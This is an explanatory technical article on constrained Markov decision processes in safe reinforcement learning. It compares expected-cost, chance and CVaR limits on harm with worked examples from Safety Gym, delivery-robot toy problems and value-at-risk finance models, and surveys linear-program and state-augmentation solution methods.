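# Expected-cost, chance and CVaR constraints in constrained Markov decision processes

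## What is a constrained Markov decision process, and what exactly is limited?

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of decision-making over time in which an agent collects reward for doing a task and must keep a separate measure of harm, the cost, within a limit. It is the standard framework in safe reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error and must meet requirements on what it does during and after learning.

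A constrained Markov decision process builds on the ordinary Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes the state of its world, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The world then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action (hence "Markov"). A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. An episode is one run from a starting state to the end, and its return is the total reward. Without constraints, the best policy is the one with the highest average return.

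A CMDP adds a second number at every step, the cost c, and a limit d. An episode of T steps has the episode cost

C = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T

and in the standard version the designer wants the highest average return among the policies whose average C is at most d. A policy over the limit is out of the running, however much reward it earns. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define the general case with any number of costs, each with its own limit. Their own experiments use one.

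### A robot with a limit of 25

The field's standard example comes from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in 2019. In one task, a simple robot that can drive and turn must reach a series of goal positions while avoiding circular hazards on the floor. It earns reward for getting closer to each goal and more for arriving. The hazards are not physical obstacles, so the robot can drive through them. The reward includes no penalty for doing so, and unsafe steps are counted only in the cost. In *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) assign a cost of 1 to each unsafe step and 0 to each safe step. Their episodes last 1,000 steps, so C is the number of unsafe steps, from 0 to 1,000. They set d = 25, which allows the robot to be unsafe for 2.5% of its steps on average.

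Ray and colleagues leave the limit to the human designer of the system rather than fixing it at 25 in the simulator, and they treat the kind of constraint as part of the algorithm. Even so, 25 remains in use. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses d = 25 and at most 1,000 steps for every task it takes from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In its navigation tasks, though, the cost of a step is the sum of several possible violations, so a step's cost can exceed 1 and C no longer simply counts unsafe steps. A limit of 25 can therefore mean somewhat different things in two papers.

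C is random. Safety Gym rearranges the hazards and goals at the start of every episode, the policy itself may choose actions at random, and in other settings the result of an action is also random. The same policy's cost can therefore differ between episodes, and a constraint compares one statistic of this cost distribution with a limit. The choice of statistic matters. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy that costs nothing in 90 episodes out of 100 and costs 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, which is within the limit of 25, but one episode in ten costs four times that limit.

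### Three numbers from one distribution

Suppose a policy has ten equally likely possible episodes, with costs 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 40 and 150. With d = 25, each of the three constraints evaluates these costs differently.

| Constraint | What must hold | Formula | On these ten episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-cost | The average of C is at most d | E[C] ≤ d | Average 24: satisfied |
| Chance | The probability that C exceeds d is at most δ | P(C > d) ≤ δ | Probability 0.2: satisfied for δ = 0.2, violated for δ = 0.1 |
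| CVaR | The average cost of the worst share α of episodes is at most d | CVaR_α(C) ≤ d | Average of the worst two, 95: violated for α = 0.2 |

The mean does not depend on how the cost is spread across episodes. Ten episodes with a cost of 24 each would have the same mean as this list, which has seven low-cost episodes and one with a very high cost.

A chance constraint limits only the share of episodes whose cost exceeds the threshold. The value-at-risk (VaR) is a quantile, the smallest cost that at most a share α of episodes exceed. For α = 0.2, the VaR of the list is 20, because exactly two episodes in ten cost more than that. Requiring the VaR to be at most d is the same as requiring the probability that C exceeds d to be at most α, and *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) uses both names for this constraint.

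Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) looks at what lies in the tail and averages it. Here the worst fifth of episodes costs 40 and 150, hence 95. When α does not divide the episodes cleanly, the general definition averages the VaR over every tail mass from 0 up to α:

CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_u(C) du

For α = 0.15 this takes the worst episode in full and half of the next one, which comes to about 113.

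If the robot spent the entire worst episode inside a hazard, raising that episode's cost from 150 to 1,000, the mean would rise from 24 to 109 and the CVaR from 95 to 520. The quantile would stay at 20, and the chance constraint at δ = 0.2 would still hold. Each of the three constraints permits some rare, large costs, which make up its residual tail.

The symbol α has opposite meanings in different papers. Here, as in Tetteh and Fleming, it is always the tail mass, so α = 0.05 means the worst 5% of episodes. Chow and colleagues use α as a confidence level and divide by 1 − α in the formula for CVaR, so the worst 5% is α = 0.95. (A sentence later they describe the result as the average of the worst α-fraction of losses, and in their chance constraint α is the cost threshold.) In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026),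 CVaR also covers the worst 1 − α of episodes. A reader who mistakes 0.95 for a tail mass will average nearly all episodes and get something close to the plain mean.

Discounting can also mislead. Many definitions, including the one in Achiam and colleagues, multiply the cost at step t by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1, so that later costs count for less. With γ = 0.99, an unsafe step halfway through a 1,000-step episode counts for less than a hundredth of one at the start. Discounting is convenient for learning algorithms but odd as a safety requirement. Chow and colleagues drop the discount from their chance constraint because, they argue, a later threat often matters as much as a present one in engineering. Tetteh and Fleming train with discounted costs but judge the finished policy on the undiscounted total. Here, C means the undiscounted total.

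### Why designers set a limit instead of a penalty

A simpler way to discourage harm is to subtract it from the reward. The designer picks a weight w, and the agent maximises reward minus w times cost. The post that introduced OpenAI's *Safety Gym* gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. The fine is hard to choose because a designer may well know how many collisions would be tolerable without knowing which fine leads to that number.

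Ray and colleagues describe the problem as having no way to determine, before training, which weight will produce the desired level of safety. Too small a weight yields an unsafe agent, and too large a weight may yield one that learns nothing. Achiam and colleagues saw both failures when they trained a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay within a region narrower than the circle. With a weight of 1, the robot pursued the reward and incurred huge costs. With a weight of 5, it kept costs down but never learned to earn any reward. They tried only weights of 1, 5 and 50, so a weight between 1 and 5 might work, but finding it would take more training runs.

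Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, a paper on constraints in deep learning generally, describe a neural network that had to lose half of its parameters. A systematic search for the right penalty weight took seven full training runs. In another test, a classifier had to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one class. None of 20 fixed weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, hit the 70% target. A method that adjusts the weight during training hit it with 15 of 20 step sizes from the same grid, although the authors concede that a finer search might have found a fixed weight that worked.

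Sometimes no such weight exists. Ramirez and colleagues show this with a toy problem: minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x below some limit between 0 and 1. If w sin x is added to the objective, any w below 1 gives a solution with sin x = 1, which exceeds the limit, while any w above 1 gives sin x = 0. No weight produces the solution the designer wanted, which lies in between. The problem is less serious for a limit on average cost, because an agent can choose at random between a bold and a cautious behaviour at the start of each episode and so reach any average between theirs. But at the critical weight, the bold behaviour, the cautious one and every mixture of them can score the same, so the weight alone still does not select the mixture that meets the limit.

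Ray and colleagues' second argument is that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, below which reducing the cost further no longer makes the system usefully safer. A limit marks that point, whereas a penalty applies to every unit of cost, so the agent keeps giving up reward for safety that nobody needs. This argument is convincing for a torque limit or an emissions allowance, but less so for a count of unsafe steps, where it would be hard to say why 25 is acceptable and 26 is not. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty may be better when there is no clear threshold or when the quantity is a preference rather than a requirement. They also argue that, regardless of saturation, limits help with accountability because anyone can check a stated limit and relaxing it is a visible decision, whereas lowering a penalty weight can pass for routine tuning.

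A constraint doesn't help if its cost function measures the wrong thing. Ray and colleagues address the criticism that constraints merely move the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward function to the cost function. They reply, partly as conjecture, that people can teach a cost function by example just as they can a reward function, and that a rule against striking humans should carry over between jobs better than a reward for assembling a particular widget.

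Many training methods for CMDPs do use a weight on cost, but the designer chooses the limit d and the algorithm finds the weight. This weight is the Lagrange multiplier λ, and the policy maximises E[R] − λ(E[C] − d), where R is the return and C is the cost. The algorithm raises λ while the average cost is above d and lowers it while the average cost is below d.

### Where the framework came from

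Constrained Markov decision processes predate modern reinforcement learning. In *Constrained Markov Decision Chains*, Derman and Veinott (1972) gave an algorithm for minimising long-run average cost under linear constraints on how often each state-action pair occurs, which include limits on a second average cost. Others had already solved a special case. Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) gathered the theory for a single controller balancing goals such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, and it remains the usual citation for the framework. In 2015, Chow and colleagues observed that researchers had largely neglected constraints on risk, as opposed to averages, and supplied learning algorithms for chance and CVaR constraints. Achiam and colleagues applied expected-cost limits to neural-network policies in 2017, and in 2019 Ray and colleagues proposed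 constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for safe exploration and Safety Gym as a common benchmark. Expected cost has remained the default throughout, and in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) list failure probabilities and CVaR as alternatives but largely assume a limit on expected cost unless they state otherwise.

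## What does a limit on expected cost allow?

Expected cost became the default mainly because it keeps the mathematics simple. The average cost of an episode is the sum of the average costs at each step, just as the average return is the sum of average rewards. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives this similarity as one reason the constraint is popular, since an algorithm that already estimates future reward can estimate future cost in the same way. If the designer knows how the environment responds to every action, the problem becomes a linear program, which standard software solves exactly.

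### The problem as a linear program

The trick is to describe a policy by how often it visits each situation instead of by its rule for acting. For an episode of T steps, let q_t(s, a) be the probability that the agent is in state s at step t and takes action a. Together these numbers form the policy's occupancy measure, and they determine its average cost:

E[C] = Σ_t Σ_{s,a} q_t(s, a) c(s, a)

Replacing c with the reward r in the same sum gives the average return. Both sums are linear in q, so doubling the probability of a costly move doubles what that move adds to the average cost.

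Not every set of numbers describes something an agent could do. The probability of being in a state at one step must equal the probability that flowed into it from the step before. Write μ(s) for the probability of starting in state s, and p(s′|s, a) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The program then chooses the numbers q_t(s, a) to

- maximise Σ_t Σ_{s,a} q_t(s, a) r(s, a), the average return,
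- subject to Σ_t Σ_{s,a} q_t(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ d, the cost limit,
- with Σ_a q_1(s, a) = μ(s) for every state s,
- with Σ_a q_{t+1}(s′, a) = Σ_{s,a} p(s′|s, a) q_t(s, a) for every state s′ and every step t before the last,
- and with every q_t(s, a) ≥ 0.

*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) uses flow conditions of this kind for episodes of fixed length. The solution gives a policy in which the agent, in state s at step t, takes action a with probability q_t(s, a) / Σ_b q_t(s, b).

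The program needs one variable for every combination of step, state and action, so it can't be used for a robot with continuous sensors. It still matters for theory because it shows that a CMDP of moderate size can be solved exactly and what form the solution takes.

Many texts print a discounted version of the program without a time index. Kushwaha and colleagues do this with an occupancy measure that includes a factor of 1 − γ, so its entries sum to one. The cost limit should then be multiplied by the same factor, but their program omits it. With γ = 0.99, the program as printed allows 100 times the intended discounted cost.

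### Why the best policy may toss a coin

Suppose a delivery robot has two routes. The short one earns a return of 10 at a cost of 40, and the long one earns 4 at a cost of 10. With a limit of d = 25 on expected cost, a robot that always takes the same route must take the long one. A robot that tosses a fair coin before each trip has an average cost of 25 and an average return of 7. No policy within the limit has a higher average return, even though the robot takes the short route on half of its trips, on average, and that route's cost is above the limit.

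Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, proved that this pattern is general. They studied long-run averages in the case where the policy with the highest reward exceeds the cost limit and some other policy stays strictly below it. The optimum is then either one deterministic policy or a biased coin flip between two, one below the limit and one above it, with the bias set so that the average cost equals the limit. The two policies both maximise reward minus the same multiple of cost. In a note added in proof, they report that the agent never needs to randomise in more than one state.

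Altman's 1999 book covers the linear program and explains that the optimal policy may be random. Randomness can be needed with only one constraint, as the two routes show, although Kushwaha and colleagues connect it with having several. More constraints can require more randomness, but Feinberg and Shwartz (1996) proved in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* that with M constraints, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic policy would.

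The possible occupancy measures form a many-sided solid with deterministic policies at its corners. Without a cost limit, the linear program always has a solution at a corner. A cost limit cuts off part of the solid, and the best remaining point may lie where the cut crosses an edge, which represents a mixture of two deterministic policies. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, show that with K constraints a mixture of at most K + 1 deterministic policies suffices, and that these policies can be ordered so that each differs from the next in a single state.

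Policies with the same expected cost can differ greatly in how their cost varies between episodes, depending on when they randomize. Suppose a robot can, at each of 1,000 steps, either cut through a hazard for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or go around it for neither. One policy cuts through with probability 0.025 at every step, independently. Its episode cost averages 25 and falls between 15 and 35 about 95% of the time. Another policy randomizes once, at the start, and with probability 0.025 cuts through at every step of the episode. Its cost also averages 25, but it is 1,000 in one episode out of 40 and zero in the others.

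At every step, both policies take the hazardous action with probability 0.025. They have the same occupancy measure, average return and average cost, and both are optimal for d = 25. Denardo and colleagues point out that two policies with equal occupancy measures have equal expected totals for every reward function. Adding more costs, each with its own average limit, would therefore not distinguish the two policies, as long as each cost depends only on the current state and action.

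### How bad can the rare episodes be?

When costs are never negative, a limit on the average does restrict the tail a little. Take any threshold x above zero. Episodes that cost at least x contribute at least x · P(C ≥ x) to the average, and the other episodes contribute at least zero. So E[C] ≥ x · P(C ≥ x), and if the average is at most d,

P(C ≥ x) ≤ d/x

This is Markov's inequality. For d = 25 it gives the following ceilings.

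| Episode cost of at least | Largest possible share of episodes |
|---|---|
| 26 | 96% |
| 50 | 50% |
| 100 | 25% |
| 250 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% |

We can't lower any of these ceilings without further information about the policy, because a policy that costs x in a share d/x of episodes and nothing in the rest has an average cost of exactly d. The last row describes the robot that tosses its coin once per episode. In the top row, a policy that costs 26 in 25 episodes out of 26 exceeds 25 almost every time and still satisfies the constraint. No policy reaches two of the ceilings at once, because reaching either one uses up the whole allowed average cost. In Safety Gym, the episode length caps the cost at 1,000. Without a cap, the same limit permits a cost of a million in one episode out of 40,000.

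In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, Lu and Yi (2026) make the same criticism, that a limit on average cost does not directly control the probability of overloads and failures. The costs of trained agents can have long tails, though not as extreme as the theory allows. One algorithm that Tetteh and Fleming tested had an average cost of 19 across all episodes and 139 across its worst tenth.

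A designer could use the inequality in reverse and set d low enough to guarantee that high-cost episodes are rare. For example, d = 1 guarantees that at most 1% of episodes cost 100 or more. But that limit is much stricter than most policies need. The robot that tosses its coin at every step has an average cost of 25 and almost never reaches 100, yet a limit of 1 would exclude it. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) also note in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a suitable limit on expected cost can imply a limit on probability, although the two are not equivalent. The inequality does not hold if costs can be negative, as they can when developers fine-tune language models, because good episodes can then offset bad ones by any amount.

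### Harms that come late

Discounting loosens the constraint further for harms late in an episode. To train with discounted costs, a designer must convert a limit on the number of unsafe steps into a limit on their discounted sum. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) does this by assuming that unsafe steps occur evenly over time, so a tolerable share ρ of unsafe steps gives a discounted limit of about ρ/(1 − γ). For 25 unsafe steps in 1,000 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 0.025/0.01 = 2.5.

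The conversion doesn't hold when the harms are unevenly spread. A robot that drives safely for 367 steps and then stays inside a hazard for the remaining 633 passes, because its discounted cost is just under 2.5. A robot that is unsafe for only the first three steps has a discounted cost of nearly 3 and fails. This is worrying for any task in which danger builds up, as when a battery drains or a machine wears out.

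One remedy is to give the cost its own discount factor, much closer to 1 than the one on reward. With a factor of 0.999, a cost at the end of a 1,000-step episode still has more than a third of the weight it would have at the start. Another remedy is to drop the discount from the constraint, since the linear program above works without one. Piunovskiy and Zhang (2024), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state*, extend the result on mixtures of deterministic policies to undiscounted totals of nonnegative costs, under mild conditions.

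### One long violation or many short ones

Even an undiscounted sum ignores how the costs are arranged within an episode. Twenty-five unsafe steps in a row have the same total cost as 25 scattered ones, but a motor that overheats for 25 seconds without a break may burn out, while one that overheats for a second at a time and cools in between may be fine. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) also points out that if each step has a tolerable level of cost, a limit on the expected total lets steps below that level cancel out steps above it.

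Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, propose expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), a measure of prolonged violations during training. For each episode, they divide the length of the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps by the length of the episode. They keep the highest value in each batch of episodes that the agent collects between updates, then average the worst of these values separately for each third of training.

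Their test world, Circle2D, rewards an agent for getting close to the centre of a circle, most of which is off limits. Episodes last 50 steps and the cost limit is 5. They compared five algorithms, with three training runs each. On the hardest level, three of them had the same cost rate, with 11% of all training steps unsafe. These were CPO, the method from *Constrained Policy Optimization*; WCSAC, which limits a CVaR instead of the mean; and SAC-LB, which uses a barrier function instead of a Lagrange multiplier. In the last third of training, CPO scored 0.20, WCSAC 0.50 and SAC-LB 0.56, which correspond to runs of about 10, 25 and 28 unsafe steps. CPO's score was the lowest even though it came from the worst of ten episodes per batch, while the other two collected one episode at a time.

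So the measure captures something that the sum misses, but a low score does not mean that a policy is safe. On the same level, the lowest late score, 0.19, belonged to an algorithm that had learned to go straight through the forbidden region. Its final policy had an average cost of 9, well over the limit, but the crossing was short. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve. They use EMCC only to describe training and leave building an objective on it to future work.

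A designer can already use the cost to penalize long violations more heavily. If the state counts consecutive unsafe steps, the cost can be 1 for the first, 2 for the second and so on. A run of 25 then costs 325, while 25 isolated steps still cost 25. The cost remains a sum over steps, so the linear program still applies, though with more states. The constraint still averages over episodes, so it can still allow rare bad ones.

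### When the average is the right quantity

None of this is a defect for harms that are small, frequent and additive, because the total over many episodes is what matters, and the average almost completely determines that total. For the robot that incurs a cost of 1,000 in one episode out of 40, the total over 10,000 independent episodes will be within 12% of 250,000 about 95% of the time. Over a million episodes, the margin shrinks to about 1.2%. An operator who pays a fixed fee for every unsafe step therefore has little reason to prefer the steadier robot.

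Much of the early theory was developed for systems like this. Beutler and Ross wrote about communication networks and computers that process enormous numbers of messages and jobs in a short time, and they argued that long-run averages suit such systems best. *FISAR* (2020) adds a practical argument for limiting the total cost over an episode instead of the cost at each step: if an agent is allowed a certain amount of violation over an episode, nobody can say in advance at which steps it should occur.

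The argument assumes that harm is proportional to cost, so that an episode costing 1,000 is exactly 40 times as bad as one costing 25, and that whoever bears the harm does so across many episodes. Both assumptions hold for electricity use when a taxi company pays the bill for its whole fleet. But both fail for the driver in an example from *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024), whose electric car must reach a charger before the battery runs out. Energy use adds up the same way, but the battery's limit applies to each trip, so a car whose average consumption per trip equals its battery's capacity could strand its driver about half the time.

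## What does a limit on the probability of violation allow?

The driver of the electric car needs the battery to last the trip, and a chance constraint, P(C > d) ≤ δ, limits the probability that it won't. With d = 25 and δ = 0.05, the cost C may exceed 25 in at most one episode in 20, on average.

### One step, one episode, a thousand episodes

A limit on the probability of harm at each step is much weaker than the same limit on a whole episode. A robot with an independent 0.1% chance of entering a hazard at each of 1,000 steps enters at least one in 63% of its episodes. The designer can keep the probability of any harm during an episode of T steps to at most δ by limiting the probability at each step to δ/T. But this rule is stricter than necessary, because an episode with ten unsafe steps counts ten times.

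Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, require the agent to stay in a safe region for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ. This is the chance constraint with a cost of 1 for each unsafe step and d = 0. They compare it with a substitute that limits the expected number of unsafe steps to δ per episode. Any policy that satisfies the substitute also satisfies the chance constraint, but the best such policy may have a lower return than the best policy under the chance constraint. The difference is at most λδT/(T + 1), where λ is the substitute's Lagrange multiplier when the substitute is written as a constraint on the fraction of safe steps. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, use a rolling version, in which an agent in the safe region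 must always have a probability of at least 1 − δ of staying there for the next T steps.

Even when a constraint limits the probability of violation over a whole episode, the probability of at least one violation grows with repeated use. If a policy violates its threshold with probability δ in each of n independent episodes, that probability is 1 − (1 − δ)^n.

| δ per episode | 10 episodes | 100 episodes | 1,000 episodes |
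|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 65% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 0.01 | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 0.001 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

To keep the probability of any violation in 1,000 episodes at 1%, the designer needs a δ of about one in 100,000. If violations share a cause, such as a faulty sensor, they come in clusters. The probability of at least one violation is then lower than in the table, but the expected number of violations is still nδ.

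### Costs beyond the threshold

The delivery robot's short route earns 10 at a cost of 40, and its long route earns 4 at a cost of 10. With d = 25 and δ = 0.1, the robot may take the short route on 10% of its trips, for an average return of 4.6. If the short route's cost rose from 40 to 4,000, the chance constraint would still allow it on 10% of trips. Under a limit of 25 on expected cost, the same rise would cut the short route's allowed share from 50% to about 0.4%.

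A chance constraint allows a policy's cost to exceed d by any amount in a share δ of episodes, as long as the rest cost at most d. P(C ≥ x) can therefore be as high as δ for every x above d. A limit d on expected cost caps P(C ≥ x) at d/x, which falls as x grows. The two caps are equal at x = d/δ. With d = 25 and δ = 0.05, this happens at 500, so the chance constraint is stricter about costs between 25 and 500 and the expected-cost constraint is stricter about larger costs. With δ = 0.01, it happens at 2,500, which is more than an episode in Safety Gym can cost when each unsafe step costs 1, so the chance constraint is stricter there about every possible cost above 25.

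### After the budget is spent

Suppose the delivery robot has one choice left in its episode. A shortcut has a reward of 10 and a cost of 10, while a detour has a reward of 4 and no cost. The cost threshold is 25.

| Cost so far | Total after the shortcut | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20, within the threshold | Shortcut |
| 20 | 30, a new violation | Detour, unless 6 more reward justifies a violation |
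| 30 | 40, but the episode was already in violation | Shortcut |

In the last row, the episode counts as a violation whichever way the robot goes, so only the reward differs. The best policy takes risks while plenty of the budget remains, avoids them when little remains, and takes them again once the budget has been exceeded.

The same conclusion follows from the Lagrangian. With a multiplier λ on the probability of violation, the policy maximises E[R] − λP(C > d), so every episode that ends over the threshold incurs the same penalty λ, however far over it ends. Once an agent can no longer avoid the penalty, it gains nothing by limiting further cost. If going over the threshold would add more than λ to its reward, the agent should do so on purpose.

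A chance constraint can allow an average cost well above its threshold. The robot can cut through a hazard at each of 1,000 steps, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 each time. If its expected cost is limited to 25, its average return is at most 25. Under a chance constraint with d = 25 and δ = 0.05, the best policy cuts through exactly 25 times in 95% of episodes and all 1,000 times in the other 5%. Its average return is 0.95 × 25 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 73.75. No policy does better, because an episode within the threshold earns at most 25 and any other episode earns at most 1,000. The average cost is also 73.75, nearly three times the threshold.

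This incentive matters only when causing harm increases reward. If the remaining hazards offer no reward, a robot that has exceeded its budget has no reason to seek or avoid them. The robot must also be able to tell that it has exceeded its budget, which it can't always do from its position alone.

Training can have the same effect. Chen and colleagues derive a gradient for the probability of staying safe, which the learning algorithm uses to adjust the policy. In their simplest estimate of this gradient, an episode with even one unsafe step contributes nothing to the safety part of the update. They call the actions that follow an early breach "irrelevant". Their improved estimate uses the actions before the breach, weighting each by the probability of staying safe afterwards, but still gives no weight to actions after the breach. Reward counts at every step, so reward alone shapes the agent's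 behaviour in states it reaches only after a breach, such as the inside of a hazard.

### Investors with a limit on value-at-risk

*Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) models a close parallel in finance, an investor who maximises the expected utility of final wealth but must keep the probability of ending below a floor at or under α. Under the best plan, the investor behaves like someone without a limit in good markets, and buys enough protection to end exactly at the floor in middling markets. The investor has no protection in the worst markets, which together have a probability of exactly α, because they are the most expensive to insure. Paying to protect against the middling markets leaves the investor poorer in the worst markets than an investor with no limit.

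In Basak and Shapiro's numerical examples, which set the floor at 90% of initial wealth, losses in the worst markets were 1% to 10% larger than without a limit. The increase is modest partly because the investor is risk-averse and dislikes each further loss even below the floor. The hazard robot has no such aversion because its reward doesn't depend on cost. Basak and Shapiro also found that an investor in danger of ending below the floor may hold more stock than one without a limit, in the hope of getting back above it.

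Their remedy limits the average shortfall below the floor, measured at present value, instead of the probability of a shortfall, so every further unit of loss counts toward the limit. The investor buys some protection even for the worst markets and never loses more there than an investor with no limit. Losses in those markets were often two to ten times as large under the VaR limit as under the shortfall limit, but the ratio depends heavily on how tight the shortfall limit is. For an investor with logarithmic utility, a three-month horizon, α = 0.05 and a shortfall limit of 1% of initial wealth, the ratio was just under two. For a more risk-averse investor with the same horizon, the two kinds of limit led to nearly equal losses.

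The market model also matters. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) added sudden price jumps and found that the jumps push the investor towards insuring every outcome, which reduces the problem. They also warn, in the abstract of *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model*, that an investor who underestimates the jumps will break the VaR limit itself.

A similar remedy works for the hazard robot. If the designer limits the average excess over the threshold, E[max(C − d, 0)], to 1, the robot's best average return falls from 73.75 to 26. Adding a second chance constraint, that at most 1% of episodes may cost more than 100, helps less. The best return falls to 37.75, but the robot can still incur a cost of 1,000 in that 1% of episodes.

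### Adding the unspent budget to the state

The linear program for expected cost works because the average cost is a sum over steps, but whether a total exceeds d is not such a sum. Neither is the VaR, and Xia and Pan (2025) point out in *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* that this rules out traditional dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step and picks the best action in each state.

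The occupancy measure doesn't determine the probability of violation either. The two policies that cut through a hazard with probability 0.025 have the same occupancy measure, but the one that decides again at every step exceeds a cost of 25 in about 45% of episodes, while the one that decides once per episode does so in 2.5%.

Ayton and Williams (2018) explain in *Vulcan* that the best action in one state also depends on how much of the allowed failure probability the policy uses elsewhere. Their planner avoids this dependence by imposing a separate condition on each possible history, which guarantees that the overall constraint holds. It took three minutes to find a policy for a problem with more than 10¹³ states. In their comparisons, its policies were on average a few percent worse than the best.

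An exact solution is to add the unspent budget b to the state. It starts at d and falls by the cost of each step, so b is negative once the agent has overspent. Let q_t(s, b) be the probability that the episode ends in violation when the agent is in state s with budget b at step t. If the policy then takes action a,

q_t(s, b) = Σ_{s′} p(s′|s, a) q_{t+1}(s′, b − c(s, a))

and after the last step q is 1 if b is negative and 0 otherwise. This is a Bellman recursion, which computes a long-run quantity one step at a time from the end. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) makes the same point: the constraint has such a recursion only if the state includes the accumulated cost.

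The budget also turns the chance constraint into an expected-cost constraint. A new cost replaces the original one and equals 1 at the step where b first becomes negative and 0 at every other step. Its expected total is P(C > d), so the limit on it is δ. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) uses a similar method for staying in a safe region. It adds one variable that records whether the system has been safe so far and another that marks the first violation.

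For randomised policies, the constraint is therefore linear in the occupancy measure of the budget-augmented state. The linear program from the previous section still works but is larger. With whole-number costs and d = 25, each ordinary state becomes 27 states, one for each budget from 0 to 25 and one for "overspent".

*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) traces the idea of tracking accumulated reward in chance-constrained problems to Xu and Mannor in 2011. It also describes Sauté RL, a later method that uses the remaining budget to aim for no violations. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) combines an augmented state with reward penalties in a framework that covers both chance constraints and limits on the average excess over a threshold.

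The drawback is that a policy that observes b can also stop limiting cost once further cost no longer counts. A designer who adds the budget should therefore decide separately what the agent must do once it has overspent, such as stop or return to base.

### When a coin toss helps

Since the augmented problem is a linear program with one limit, the best policy may again need to randomise. If the agent picks one of several policies at the start of each episode, its violation probability is the weighted average of theirs, so the constraint is also linear in the weights. Shen and colleagues prove that, for their rolling constraint and under mild conditions, some optimal policy randomises between at most two actions in each state. When δ = 0, a deterministic policy is enough.

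In their numerical example, a point has to travel to a goal past several dangerous regions, and the allowed violation probability is 17%. The direct path through the middle exceeds that limit, so a deterministic policy has to go around, which earned a mean reward of 0.87. A randomized policy that sometimes took the middle path and otherwise kept further from the dangerous regions earned 1.83 with the same violation probability. The advantage disappeared at a limit of about 22%, where a deterministic policy could take the middle path every time.

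Shen and colleagues train several policies with existing algorithms, then use a linear program to set the weights for choosing randomly between two of them. The program takes a weighted average of the two policies' violation probabilities, which is correct if the agent chooses once per episode. Their algorithm chooses again at every step, so the actual violation probability may differ from that average. Their Safety Gym experiments limit expected cost rather than the probability of violation, so they don't test this.

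### Learning the violation probabilities from data

So far the recursion has assumed known transition probabilities. Lu and Yi show how to use it when a learner has to estimate them. Their costs are discounted and their episodes are infinite, so they ignore costs after a point where the discounted remainder is negligible. They reduce the starting budget to allow for that remainder, round it down to a grid, and round each step's cost up. These changes can only overstate the probability of violation.

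The learner samples transitions for every state and action, then computes a table of violation probabilities using the worst transition probabilities consistent with the data. If a policy's violation probability in the table is at most δ, the policy satisfies the real constraint with high confidence. The same samples work for every policy, including one the learner chose after seeing the data. Testing each policy separately would be impractical because the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states.

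Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the number of sampled transitions required is

|S||A| × [1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²)]

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, ε is the acceptable loss of return and ρ is a safety margin. The guarantee compares the learned policy with the best one whose violation probability, after rounding, is at most δ − ρ. The first term is the usual cost of learning a good policy, and it would be the same without a constraint. The second is the cost of certifying safety near the boundary, and it quadruples when the margin halves. With γ = 0.99, the two terms are equal for ε = 0.5 and ρ = 0.005. Lu and Yi also prove that no learner can do substantially better in the worst case.

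The result assumes that each action has a limited number of possible next states and that there is a planning oracle, a solver that finds a nearly optimal policy among those that pass the test. Lu and Yi don't claim that such a solver is fast, and they prove that exact planning with deterministic policies is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. Their proof encodes the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Each step offers one item, with its value as reward and its weight as cost. Nothing in this construction is random, so the expected cost equals the actual cost and the same proof applies to expected-cost constraints. The difficulty comes from ruling out randomised policies and is not specific to chance constraints.

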